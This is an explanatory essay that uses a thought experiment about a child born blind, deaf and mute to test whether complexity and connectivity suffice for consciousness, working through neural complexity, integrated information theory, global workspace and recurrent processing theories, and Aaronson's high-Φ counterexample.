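# Could a system of complexity and connections be conscious? The thought experiment of a child born blind, deaf and mute

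## What does the thought experiment take away, and what does it leave?

One common view of the mind holds that consciousness arises from complexity, so that experience occurs once enough connected parts process enough information together. The view is appealing partly because the human brain, which everybody agrees can be conscious, is also among the most intricately connected objects known. Related formal theories include integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's cause-and-effect structure exceeds that of its parts, and global workspace theory, which ties it to a brain-wide network that makes selected information available to many processes at once. Other researchers regard the view as a habit that nobody has examined properly. Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, list it among the hidden assumptions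 of research on machine consciousness and trace it to the medieval Great Chain of Being, a ranking from God through humans, animals and plants down to inorganic matter.

A thought experiment offers a way to test the view. Imagine a child born blind, deaf and unable to speak. The child has a brain, and the brain has its billions of connections, but eyes and ears deliver nothing and the child cannot tell anybody what its life is like. Is it conscious? Somebody who holds the complexity view can argue as follows:

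1. Consciousness arises in any system whose connected parts process enough information together.
2. A child born without sight, hearing or speech still has a brain whose connected parts process information in this way.
3. Therefore the child is conscious.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are, but both premises have problems. Premise 1 gives no figure for "enough" and does not define what to count. Schleisman and Levin complain that the field has no good definition of complexity in the relevant sense. A common mathematical definition, incompressibility (how far a description of the thing resists shortening), is unsuitable and would give random noise a top score. Premise 2 is a factual claim about development. A brain that develops without two of its main inputs may not form the connections it otherwise would, so the fact that the child has a brain does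 not establish the premise.

### What "conscious" has to mean

The argument needs "conscious" in its broadest sense, which is having experience of any kind. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the standard formula, in which an organism counts as conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. A faint ache or a smell would be enough, even if the child had no name for it.

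Being awake is different from having experiences. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, describe "awake and responsive" as the most frequent use of the word "conscious", but a dreamer is asleep and still has experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, counts the difference between wakefulness and sleep among the "easy problems", which we could solve by finding a neural or computational mechanism. For him, the hard problem is why any such mechanism comes with experience. He also counts the integration of information as an easy problem, which bears on premise 1. On his view, a complete account of how a brain integrates information would still leave open why the person feels anything.

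Experience does not require a concept of oneself either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) observes that if being conscious required explicit, conceptual self-awareness, many animals and even young children might not qualify. Sceptics about newborn consciousness sometimes ask how a baby could have any idea of "I". Psyche's *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?* replies that they have confused two terms, because an experience can occur without a self. Experience can also occur without thought, which matters for the child. Nagel takes it that animals without language or thought have experiences, although they hold no beliefs about them.

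That leaves report, which covers any word, sign or movement by which a subject tells others what it experiences. Experimenters rely on report to compare how the brain responds to the same stimulus when a person notices it and when they miss it. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, call report an important criterion but add that it does not apply to infants or animals. The philosopher Tim Bayne also notes in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness* that infants cannot tell anyone what they think or feel. At birth, then, the imagined child is no less able to report its experience than any other baby.

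Sergent and de Vignemont also distinguish three questions: whether a being can be conscious at all, what state it is in at a given moment (asleep, under anaesthesia), and whether it consciously perceives some particular thing. The thought experiment is about the first question.

Rosenthal and Weisberg object that defenders of Nagel's formula build into the definition the idea that no scientific explanation could succeed. They grant that the everyday phrase "what it's like" carries no such commitment, and the thought experiment needs only the everyday phrase. A more consequential dispute concerns higher-order theories, according to which a mental state is conscious only if the subject represents itself as being in that state. Sergent and de Vignemont note that young infants may lack the sophistication this seems to require. If such a theory is right, the child might have no conscious states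 for some time after birth, even if all its senses worked. But supporters of such a theory have to argue for it, because it does not follow from the meaning of the word "conscious".

The same goes for the complexity view. Nagel allows in a footnote that perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, but adds that nobody could discover this merely by analysing the concept of experience. Premise 1 is therefore a claim about the world, and anyone who asserts it needs to give evidence.

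### What reaches the brain

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, does much of the detailed work of perception, language and planning. The thalamus, near the centre of the brain, passes on signals from nearly all the senses (smell has a more direct route). Dense connections run in both directions between the thalamus and the cortex, so neuroscientists often treat them as one thalamocortical system. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It regulates breathing and heartbeat, helps keep the rest of the brain awake and receives many of the signals from the internal organs.

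A child born without sight and hearing can keep all the other senses, and there are more of these than the three left from the usual count of five. Besides touch, smell and taste, the child can have a sense of balance, which depends on an organ in the inner ear, and can feel warmth, cold and injury through the skin. Proprioception tracks the position and movement of the limbs. Interoception covers hunger, breath, heartbeat and internal pain.

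How much the thought experiment removes therefore depends on how far one takes it, and people often move from a mild version to a drastic one without noticing. It helps to distinguish three cases.

| | What the child lacks | What still reaches its brain |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | Sight, hearing and speech | Touch, smell, taste, balance and all feeling from its own body |
| Case B | Every sense directed at the outside world | Position and movement of the limbs; hunger, breath, heartbeat, pain from within |
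| Case C | Every signal from the world and from the body | Nothing; only the brain's own activity remains |

Case A is the child as first described, and some real people are in this condition or close to it. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, is the example most writers use. Nagel, who used the case in passing, wrote that he could not access the character of the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably could not access his, but that each could still believe the other's experience had such a character. So our failure to imagine the child's inner life is not evidence that the child has none.

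Balance is hard to classify in Case B because the organ in the inner ear senses both the movement of the child's own head and the pull of gravity. Counting balance as an outward sense, and so removing it, avoids the ambiguity. *Strange Baby* (2011), a philosophical blog post, describes a similar but stranger case in which evil neuroscientists keep a human baby's brain in nutritive fluid. Tubes supply oxygen and food. Connections to the brain's reward and punishment centre make the right nutritive inputs rewarding and make deprivation or drift from a stable internal state punishing. The neuroscientists have also attached extra neural tissue, including one appendage with ten times as many neurons and connections as an ordinary human brain. The brain therefore has far more connections than normal but only a reduced body, so a reader who doubts that the baby is conscious cannot attribute that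 doubt to a shortage of neurons.

People on internet forums debate Case C, usually without distinguishing it from Case B. In *Implications of empty consciousness*, CasKev (2018) imagined a human born disconnected from all of its senses, with the vital processes still running. CasKev supposed that consciousness would arise anyway but stay completely empty, a bare awareness of existing. Another contributor answered that being aware of nothing is the same as being unaware, much as being married to nobody is the same as being single. This reply assumes that a brain without input has nothing to be aware of, but such a brain might still produce something like a dream or a thought. Philosophers use the term "pure thinker" for a possible being that thinks but has never been able to sense or form images. Case C is an idealisation, because a living brain needs blood and cells in the brainstem respond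 to the carbon dioxide in that blood, so the brain is never completely cut off from the body.

It also matters when the loss of the senses begins. Cognitive Philosophy's *I Sense, Therefore I Think* removes the senses one at a time and then all together, first from an adult and then from a baby. It argues that the adult would remain conscious because thoughts and memories would remain, while the baby would never have had anything to think about. Replying to a reader, the author explained this difference by saying that what consciousness needs to develop may differ from what it needs to continue. He then conceded that a newborn is probably already conscious to a minimal degree, because its senses have been working in the womb. If he is right, a test of what consciousness needs to develop has to remove the senses before they begin to function, not at birth. One contributor to the forum discussion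 *What Is Consciousness?* described such a case, in which a person perceives nothing from conception until the age of five, when all the senses start working at once.

### Why muteness is not a third missing sense

Blindness and deafness keep signals from getting in, while muteness keeps one kind of signal from getting out. A child who cannot speak receives as much as one who can, apart from the sound and feel of its own voice. Adding muteness therefore takes almost nothing away from the brain, but it leaves other people with less evidence of whether the child is conscious. Schleisman and Levin give the extreme example of locked-in syndrome, in which a person is completely or almost completely paralysed while cognition and consciousness stay generally intact. Doctors can find it extremely difficult to diagnose because the behaviour they would normally go by is missing.

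The word "mute" is misleading, and the National Association of the Deaf (NAD), in *Community and Culture*, calls "deaf-mute" offensive and technically inaccurate. Deaf people generally have working vocal cords, but speech is hard for them because controlling a voice usually requires hearing it. They communicate by sign language, lip-reading, voice and other means, and most have a language or could acquire one. The imagined child's silence therefore follows largely from its deafness and from an unstated assumption that nobody has found another way to communicate with it. That is a lot to assume in Case A, where the child can feel and someone could spell words into its palm.

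In Case B the assumption becomes reasonable. A child that cannot perceive other people at all cannot learn a language from them, although a grimace at internal pain might still give an observer some evidence of that pain. In Case C even a movement would not be a report, because the child could have no idea that anyone was there to receive it.

### What a conscious or an unconscious child would prove

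A condition is necessary for consciousness if nothing can be conscious without it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is conscious. Premise 1 is that enough complexity is sufficient for consciousness. Much of the confusion around the thought experiment comes from treating evidence about what is necessary for consciousness as if it settled what is sufficient.

If the child in Case A is conscious, then sight, hearing and speech are not necessary for consciousness. It does not follow that complexity is sufficient, because the child also has a living body that it must keep alive, a working brainstem, and touch, smell, taste and balance. Any of these might make the difference. For example, Schleisman and Levin suggest that Keller and people with very unusual brains may be conscious because their brainstems and interoception are intact.

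They present Keller as having "less complexity" in her sensory input and an undiminished conscious life, and they count this against the complexity view. But a brain that receives sparse input can still be richly connected. Her case is evidence against the idea that consciousness requires a wide range of sensory input, and it does not affect premise 1.

Showing that the child is conscious would also not prove the premises that imply it, because many other theories predict the same thing. At most, it would be weak evidence for the complexity view, since the view's prediction could have turned out to be false.

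If the child were unconscious and its brain were fully complex, in whatever sense premise 1 requires, that single case would refute premise 1. But if the missing senses had left the brain with fewer or poorer connections, premise 2 would fail instead, and the defender of complexity could accept the result without giving anything up. The test is therefore fair only if somebody can measure the brain's complexity independently of whether the child is judged to be conscious, and if the defender says beforehand how much complexity is enough. Otherwise the defender could say of any unconscious brain, after the fact, that it was not quite complex enough.

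Finding the child conscious would prove more in Case B than in Case A, and most in Case C, where it would show that no sense of any kind is necessary for consciousness. But even in Case C the brain would be living human tissue with a brainstem, so the result would not prove that complexity is sufficient in every system. If the child in Case C were unconscious, the result would be hard to interpret, because the case removes both the outward senses and the signals from the body. Only a comparison with Case B could suggest which loss mattered.

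## How could consciousness arise from complexity and connections?

Testing the complexity view requires defining complexity first. What we already know about human brains rules out the simplest definition, a count, by which a brain is conscious if it has enough neurons with enough connections between them. If that definition worked, we could in principle settle the thought experiment easily by counting the child's neurons.

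### Why a count fails

Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head that helps to coordinate movement. The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, put the number at 69 billion out of 86 billion. The cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion, or 19% of the total, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. These figures are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the total of 86 billion comes from the brains of only four men, which places the average between about 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, points to a range of 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty matters little because the imbalance is so large. *Small but Mighty* gives the cerebellum over 50 billion neurons, which is still more than twice as many as the cortex.

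Tononi and Koch report that people who lose part or nearly all of the cerebellum to a stroke or an injury walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but do not complain that their consciousness has shrunk. If the number of neurons were what counted, such a loss should be devastating for consciousness. A few people are born without a cerebellum. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) reviews the living cases. One was a 24-year-old woman with no cerebellum, who had mild to moderate movement problems and some difficulty articulating words. Another was a 26-year-old with similar movement problems who was also poor at learning to associate a movement with a signal.

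Costanzo and colleagues reject the popular idea that people with little or no cerebellum have no symptoms. Some have had serious trouble with planning, attention, language or social behaviour, and most keep small remnants of cerebellar tissue. The girl the team followed from age five to fifteen had a mild intellectual impairment that later grew worse. Her cortex was also malformed, so the missing cerebellum may not be the cause. But these people talk, go to school and sit through long batteries of tests, and nothing in the reports suggests that they lack conscious experience.

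This shows only that the cerebellum is not necessary for consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the number of neurons could reply that 16 billion are enough and the cerebellum's 69 billion are surplus. They could even say that the cerebellum has its own experiences, which never reach the parts of the brain that control speech. Patients' reports cannot rule this out, but it would mean that each person's brain contains a second conscious subject with four times as many neurons as the first, and no evidence supports that.

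Deep sleep is harder to explain by counting neurons and connections, because consciousness seems to fade a great deal while a single brain keeps the same number of both. People woken from the deepest sleep, especially in the first half of the night, often have nothing to report. In the 2004 paper *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi notes that cortical neurons fire on average about as often in this stage as in quiet wakefulness. But about once a second, virtually all of them switch together between firing and silence, which produces the slow waves that electrodes on the scalp pick up. The loss of consciousness is relative, because some awakenings from slow-wave sleep do yield dreams, and a person with nothing to report may have forgotten a dream.

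Generalised epileptic seizures, which involve both halves of the brain, suggest that consciousness does not depend simply on the amount of brain activity. Neurons fire intensely and in step during such a seizure, and the person loses consciousness. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) point out in *Consciousness and complexity* that the brain's overall energy use falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia but rises in generalised seizures, so it cannot serve as an index of consciousness. If people really are unconscious during these seizures, a brain can have all its parts and connections, and be intensely active, yet still lack experience.

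Some versions of the complexity view already focus on processing instead of parts. In Hut, Alford and Tegmark (2005), *On Math, Matter and Mind*, a debate between three physicists, Max Tegmark wrote that "consciousness is the way information feels when being processed". He admitted that nobody had proved this. His co-author Mark Alford objected that learning more about the brain gives our concepts of mental things no new foundation. A more specific problem is that the cerebellum also processes information. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), Tegmark described broad agreement on a stricter condition, that a conscious system must process information in an integrated way and not consist of nearly independent parts. Writers who start from connections tend to add similar conditions. Semmler (2026), in *SYSTEMS EXPLAINING SYSTEMS*, a speculative preprint by a master's student,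 derives consciousness from forming connections, but only where higher systems learn and interpret what lower ones are doing.

### Neural complexity

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman made the idea precise in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They started from the fact that, in the brains of higher vertebrates, small areas specialise and act fairly independently of their neighbours, but the whole brain works together during perception and behaviour. Their measure, neural complexity, is high if specialisation and cooperation coexist, and low if the parts of a system are completely independent or completely dependent. Random noise scores zero because its parts are all independent, so the measure avoids the fault that Schleisman and Levin found in incompressibility.

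The definition has four steps, each of which builds on the one before.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about which state a system is in. If p is the probability of each possible state, then

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p.

One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four independent tosses have 4 bits.

*Mutual information* is how much the state of one part, A, reveals about the state of another part, B:

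MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the two parts taken together. Two independent coins have a mutual information of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If the second coin always copies the first, the pair has only two possible states, and the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

*Integration* extends this to any number of units. It is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole system:

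I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X).

Integration increases as the units constrain one another more. It would be a poor measure of complexity on its own, because it is highest when all the units do exactly the same thing.

*Neural complexity* therefore looks at subsets of different sizes. Take every single unit and calculate its mutual information with all the rest, then average the results. Do the same for every pair, every group of three and so on, up to half the system, and add up the averages:

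C(X) = Σ ⟨MI(subset of size k; the rest)⟩, for k from 1 to n/2,

where n is the number of units and the angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of size k. Going past half would only repeat the same divisions from the other side.

A system of four units, each either on or off, is small enough to work through by hand. Let u and v be two independent fair coin tosses. A unit written "u XOR v" is on if exactly one of u and v is on. Four units can divide into two pairs in three ways: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23.

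| System | Units 1 to 4 | Integration | Average for single units | Average for pairs | Neural complexity | Weakest even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | four separate tosses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | u, u, u, u | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two pairs | u, v, u, v | 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 0 |
| Mixed | u, v, u XOR v, u | 2 | 1 | 5/3 | 8/3 | 1 |

For the independent system, no unit reveals anything about any other, so every value is zero.

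In the system of copies, every subset has an entropy of 1 bit, as does the whole. Each division therefore gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit of mutual information. The average is 1 bit for single units and 1 bit for pairs, so neural complexity is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

In the system of two pairs, the whole has an entropy of 2 bits. Each single unit shares 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit with the other three, because one of them is its copy. The even splits 12|34 and 14|23 both put one u and one v on each side, so the two sides share 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The split 13|24 puts both copies of u on one side and both copies of v on the other, so the two sides share 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. The average over the three even splits is (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4/3. Adding the 1 bit for single units gives a neural complexity of 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

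The mixed system also has an entropy of 2 bits, since u and v determine everything else. Each single unit again shares 1 bit with the rest. In the splits 12|34 and 13|24, the two halves share 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The split 14|23 puts the two copies of u together, so its halves share 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit. The average over the three splits is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 5/3 bits. Adding the 1 bit for single units gives a neural complexity of 1 + 5/3 = 8/3 bits.

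These results are mostly what one would want. The copies have the highest integration but a lower complexity than the mixed system, much as neurons that all fire together in a seizure are highly integrated but differ little in what they do. The awkward result is that the system of two pairs has a higher complexity than the copies, although it is two separate systems that share nothing. The average hides this separation because two of the three even splits cut through both pairs. Anyone who thinks a conscious mind has to be a single thing will therefore want to know the weakest cut, which is zero for the two pairs and 1 bit for the mixed system.

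### From correlation to cause

The 1994 paper describes computer simulations that tested which kinds of wiring produce high neural complexity. Networks had high complexity when they shared features of the cerebral cortex, including dense connections, strong local groups, and links that mostly run in both directions. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* describes later studies in which Tononi and Sporns began with random networks, repeatedly made small changes to the wiring, and kept the versions with the highest neural complexity. The resulting networks were made of modules, like those that anatomists find in real cortex.

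Tononi and Edelman connected the measure to consciousness in 1998 in their dynamic core hypothesis. Sarasso and colleagues trace later research on consciousness and brain complexity back to this proposal. Tononi and Edelman argued from introspection that each experience is unified and differs from a huge number of others the person could have had. They inferred that the neural process behind experience should have the same two features. On their hypothesis, a group of neurons contributes directly to consciousness only if it belongs to a cluster that becomes tightly integrated within a few hundred milliseconds and is capable of many different patterns of activity. Neither the right wiring nor fast two-way signalling is enough without this large repertoire.

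The hypothesis predicts that interactions within the brain can support high complexity, and with it consciousness, even if no sensory signals come in and no movements go out, as happens in dreaming. This prediction bears directly on the imagined child. As Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1996) explain in *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain*, neural complexity was first used to describe a neural system isolated from its environment, so the measure has never depended on input.

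Neural complexity has a second weakness besides the averaging. It relies on correlations, which do not show that the parts of a system affect each other. If the four copies in the example had no connections between them and each received the signal u from outside, they would score the same as four units that keep each other synchronized. The value for the weakest even split in the table has the same weakness, because it is only a mutual information. It is not Φ, which cannot be calculated without knowing how the units affect each other.

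### Integrated information theory

Tononi introduced Φ to deal with both weaknesses. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), he compares a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, in front of a screen that turns on and off. Both can distinguish light from dark. The photodiode has only two possible states, so its response carries 1 bit of information. The person could have seen any frame of any possible film on that screen, so seeing plain light rules out all the others and carries far more information.

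A large repertoire is not enough, though. A camera chip with a million photodiodes has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, and nobody thinks that it is conscious. If someone cut the chip into its separate photodiodes, the camera would work just as well. Doing the same to the parts of the brain that underlie consciousness would be a disaster. Tononi's proposal was that consciousness corresponds to the information a system can integrate, and the original way to calculate it was as follows:

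1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, so that A goes through everything it could possibly send, and measure the mutual information between A and B. Since the noise does not depend on B, anything the two parts share must be due to the effect of A on B.
3. Do the same from B to A and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one across which the parts affect each other least, allowing for the fact that small parts can carry less information. The value for this weakest division is Φ.
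5. Calculate Φ for every subset of the system and discard any subset that lies inside a larger one with a higher Φ. The subsets that remain are called complexes, and only a complex has experience.

This explains the cases in which counting neurons or connections fails to predict consciousness. Patches of the cerebellum work largely independently of one another, so under the theory it is many small complexes, each with a low Φ. Tononi simulated such an arrangement with three modules of eight strongly connected units, and each module formed its own complex with a Φ of 20 bits. Adding more modules would add neurons without raising Φ. A network whose connections he had optimised for Φ reached 74 bits. In deep sleep the connections remain, but in simulations the sleeping network responds in the same way whichever part of it is disturbed, so its Φ falls. Researchers developed the perturbational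 complexity index for human patients from this idea.

The theory has changed a good deal since then. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, made the measure depend on the state a system is in at the time, and *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* follows the line of development to the current version, IIT 4.0, which dates from 2023. Version 4.0 starts from the claim that experience exists and adds five axioms, properties that its supporters take to be true of every possible experience:

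- An experience is *intrinsic*: it exists for the subject and not for an onlooker.
- It is *specific*: it is this experience and not one of the countless others.
- It is *unified*: it does not break down into separate experiences.
- It is *definite*: it contains what it contains, and no more.
- It is *structured*: it has distinct contents that relate to one another.

Tononi and Koch had listed much the same properties in 2014, with examples. Someone reading the word "honeymoon" does not have one experience of "honey" and another of "moon". An experience of pure darkness and silence is specific too, partly because it is not full of light and sound.

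Supporters then translate each axiom into a requirement on physical systems. The central notion is cause-effect power, which a system has over itself if its present state constrains which states it could have been in a moment ago and which it could be in next. Of all the allowed ways to cut the system's connections, the weakest partition is the one that changes these causes and effects least. If that cut changes nothing, the system is a collection of parts with no experience of its own. Otherwise, the system is irreducible. Among overlapping candidate systems, only the most irreducible counts as conscious.

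In the 2014 version, Φ measures how much the whole cause-effect structure changes when the system is cut at its weakest point. In version 4.0, small φ measures how irreducible the system is as a whole, while capital Φ adds up the irreducibility of all the causes, effects and overlaps between them that make up its structure. Capital Φ corresponds to the system's level of consciousness, and the shape of the structure corresponds to what the experience is like.

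Tononi and Koch infer from this that gradually weakening the roughly 200 million fibres between the brain's two hemispheres would eventually split one mind into two. The split would happen suddenly, after a tiny further change, when the Φ of the whole dropped below that of each hemisphere.

In practice, nobody can calculate Φ exactly for anything like a brain, as Tononi and Koch concede. Simpler substitutes exist, but in *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) tested six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight units and found no two that agreed across all their analyses.

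### Why the senses drop out

According to the theory, an intact cortex could be conscious even if it were nearly silent. This follows from the definition of cause-effect power, though it sounds absurd if one thinks that neurons produce consciousness by firing. For example, a unit might fire if exactly one of its two inputs fired a moment ago, and otherwise stay silent. If it is firing now, exactly one input fired; if it is silent, either both fired or neither did. Each state rules out two of the four possible input patterns, so the unit constrains the past as much when silent as when firing.

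A silent unit matters only if it could have fired. If a drug had blocked it, its silence would not rule out any state of its inputs, because it would have been silent whatever they did. Tononi and Koch therefore distinguish an inactive cortex, whose neurons could fire but don't, from an inactivated one, whose neurons can't. On their theory, only the inactive cortex could be conscious. They suggest that some meditators come close to this state when they aim for awareness without content. The theory would also allow CasKev's "empty consciousness", the bare awareness he imagined in a person born without senses. But a silent cortex would still have a definite structure, so its experience would not be completely empty.

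If a silent cortex can be conscious, then signals from the senses are not necessary for consciousness. Tononi argued in 2004 that the pathways leading into the cortex affect what we experience but are not part of the system that has the experience. People who lose the use of their retinas as adults still have vivid visual images and dreams, while showing pictures to a sleeper whose eyes are held open produces no visual experience. In Tononi's simulations, adding or removing separate input or output pathways hardly changed the Φ of the main complex. On this theory, then, the child's muteness makes no direct difference either.

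One of these simulations comes close to the child's deafness. Tononi connected a "visual" and an "auditory" group of units to a third group, which stood for areas that serve no single sense. All three groups formed one complex with a Φ of 61 bits. When he simulated a profound deactivation of the auditory group, it dropped out of the complex, but Φ fell only to 57 bits. If the brain works like this model, losing a sense would greatly change the kind of experience but barely reduce the amount. But the model has only a handful of units, and its auditory group was already connected when he deactivated it. In a child born deaf, the corresponding areas would have developed without sound.

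*An information integration theory of consciousness* gives the senses an indirect role in consciousness. Sensory input shapes the connections within the cortex through development and learning, just as the environment shaped them earlier through evolution. Tononi writes that damage to the retina leaves colour in dreams and imagination intact, except in people blind from birth. Integrated information theory therefore implies that a child without senses would be conscious if its brain had still developed the right structure. This is a version of premise 2 in the original argument.

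The theory also does not support premise 1 as it stands. A network in which signals only run forward has a Φ of zero, however many units it has and however much it processes. Tononi and Koch hold that a conventional digital computer would experience next to nothing even while it faithfully simulated a human brain, because experience depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another, not on what they compute. Someone who believes that complex enough processing must produce experience would have to say that the computer running the simulation does have experience.

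### Broadcasting and feedback

Two other theories tie consciousness to a particular organisation, but they focus on what the brain does with a signal. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, specialised systems process information in parallel, most of it unconsciously. Information becomes conscious by being selected for the workspace, where memory, planning and speech can use it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version, in which the selected signal sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity involving networks in the frontal and parietal cortex.

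On global workspace theory, more connections would not make a system conscious if it had no workspace. The cerebellum is an example, since its patches cannot share their results with each other. In deep sleep the workspace exists, but no signal spreads through it in the required way. Global workspace theory can therefore account for the same contrasts as integrated information theory. The two theories differ on the silent cortex, where a supporter of the workspace would say that there is no experience because no activity is being broadcast.

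Under recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed, consciousness doesn't require a workspace. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward from the early visual areas of the cortex to the later ones. The later areas then send signals back, and the two levels begin to influence each other. Lamme holds that the forward sweep is unconscious and that visual experience begins with the two-way exchange, even if the signals never reach the systems for planning and speech. If so, a person could experience something without being able to report it.

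Recordings from monkeys fit the idea that the first sweep is not enough. Tononi describes many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex that at first fire more strongly when a figure appears, whether or not the animal indicates that it has seen the figure. After 80 to 100 milliseconds, their firing does predict whether it has. The same neurons seem to matter for experience at one moment and not at another, which the number of neurons alone could not explain. But the delay alone does not show that feedback is responsible, and supporters of the other theories can also accept the finding.

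### What the theories imply for the child

The table applies these ideas to the three cases. Its entries are inferences from what each theory requires, and all assume that the child's brain has developed well enough to meet that requirement.

| Theory | Case A: no sight, hearing or speech | Case B: bodily signals only | Case C: no signals at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic core hypothesis | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious if the brain's own activity is unified and varied |
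| Integrated information theory | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious if the cortex keeps its cause-effect structure, even when nearly silent |
| Global workspace theory | Conscious when, for example, a touch or smell enters the workspace | Conscious when, for example, hunger or pain enters the workspace | Conscious only if the brain produces a content of its own and broadcasts it |
| Recurrent processing theory | Conscious when signals from the remaining senses set off two-way exchange | Conscious when bodily signals do the same | Unclear, because the theory is mainly about perception; perhaps conscious if activity from within sets off the same exchange |

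Case A does not help us choose between the theories, because they all allow the child to be conscious. Case B is only slightly more informative. A supporter of global workspace theory has to show that hunger or pain can reach the workspace in a child who has never perceived anything outside its body, whereas in integrated information theory the child's consciousness does not directly depend on whether these signals arrive.

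The two theories disagree mainly about Case C, and whether they do depends on what the brain does without input. If the child's cortex is intact and ready to respond but almost inactive, integrated information theory implies that the child is conscious, and global workspace theory implies that it is not. If the cortex produces something like a dream, the child can be conscious under both theories. If it produces the slow waves of deep sleep, both imply that the child has little or no experience, despite all its neurons and connections.

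## Is complexity enough for consciousness?

Conscious brains are complex, at least in the sense that their parts do different things and still share information. Premise 1 of the original argument implies the converse, that any system with enough complexity of the right kind is conscious. Examples of complex conscious brains cannot establish this, however many there are. Every being we are confident is conscious, like the child in Case A, has a living body and a brainstem as well as a complex brain, so we cannot tell from these cases which of these features produces experience.

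We can try to separate complexity from consciousness by asking whether consciousness varies with complexity among people, or by looking for complex systems that seem to have no experience.

### Unusual brains

Schleisman and Levin compare only humans, since a comparison between species would have to assume which species are conscious. They argue that human brains and abilities vary enormously but consciousness does not vary with them. One of their examples is EG, a woman born without a left temporal lobe, a region that most people rely on for language. She finished graduate school and learned Russian so well that she has dreamed in it. Another is a 44-year-old tax professional who discovered from a scan that fluid filled most of his skull, leaving what they describe as roughly 5% of a brain. They add that about 8% of men are colour-blind, and nobody thinks these men are less conscious.

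These cases are good evidence that consciousness does not require one standard brain layout, but weaker evidence against the claim that it depends on complexity. A cortex without one of its lobes can still have specialised parts that share information, which is what neural complexity measures. Fluid in the skull can squeeze brain tissue as well as destroy it, so a small volume on a scan does not show how many neurons or connections survive. A defender of premise 1 could also say that consciousness needs a minimum level of complexity, which all these people far exceed.

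Schleisman and Levin are more persuasive about behaviour. They describe Amazon warehouse workers, who wear scanners that display where to go and what to pick up while a timer counts down. An alien who watched only this work would see a few repetitive movements and might badly underestimate the workers. Simple behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a being lacks experience, and this applies to a child who can do little that others understand.

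They also suggest that consciousness may not arise from cognition, but may use whatever cognitive machinery is available. The human cases do not support this over the ordinary view, because EG would have the same abilities and dreams on either view.

### A simple system with a very high Φ

If Φ measures the right kind of complexity, a system with a high enough Φ should be conscious. In his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described simple systems that have an enormous Φ but that he thinks nobody would call conscious.

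His system has n units, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number. At every step, each unit replaces its number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The weights for each unit are successive powers of a single number, so together they form what mathematicians call a Vandermonde matrix. Each step therefore evaluates a polynomial at several points, which is also how some error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs work.

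A version with four units and p = 11 is small enough to check by hand. If the units hold a, b, c and d, then at the next step

units 1 and 2 both become a + b + c + d,

units 3 and 4 both become a + 2b + 4c + 8d,

keeping the remainder after division by 11 in each case. The table below follows Tononi's 2004 method for calculating Φ. Each effect is the uncertainty that random numbers in one group produce in the next state of the other. A unit that could take any of 11 values with equal probability has an entropy of log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

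| Division | Effect of first group on second (bits) | Effect of second group on first (bits) | Total (bits) | Total per unit of the smaller group (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 3.46 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 4 | 6.92 | 6.92 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | 6.92 | 6.92 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| Any one unit and the other three | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 6.92 |

With the correction for the size of the smaller group, the weakest division separates units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4. Random values for a and b can set units 3 and 4 to any of 11 values, but the two units always take the same value, so together they add only 3.46 bits. The total across this division is 6.92 bits, which is the system's Φ and half the information that four such units can hold.

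The same recipe works for any larger n that divides by four, with a large enough p, and gives

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p.

Φ therefore grows without limit as one adds units. Aaronson estimates that with about 10¹⁴ units, which existing computers could provide, Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

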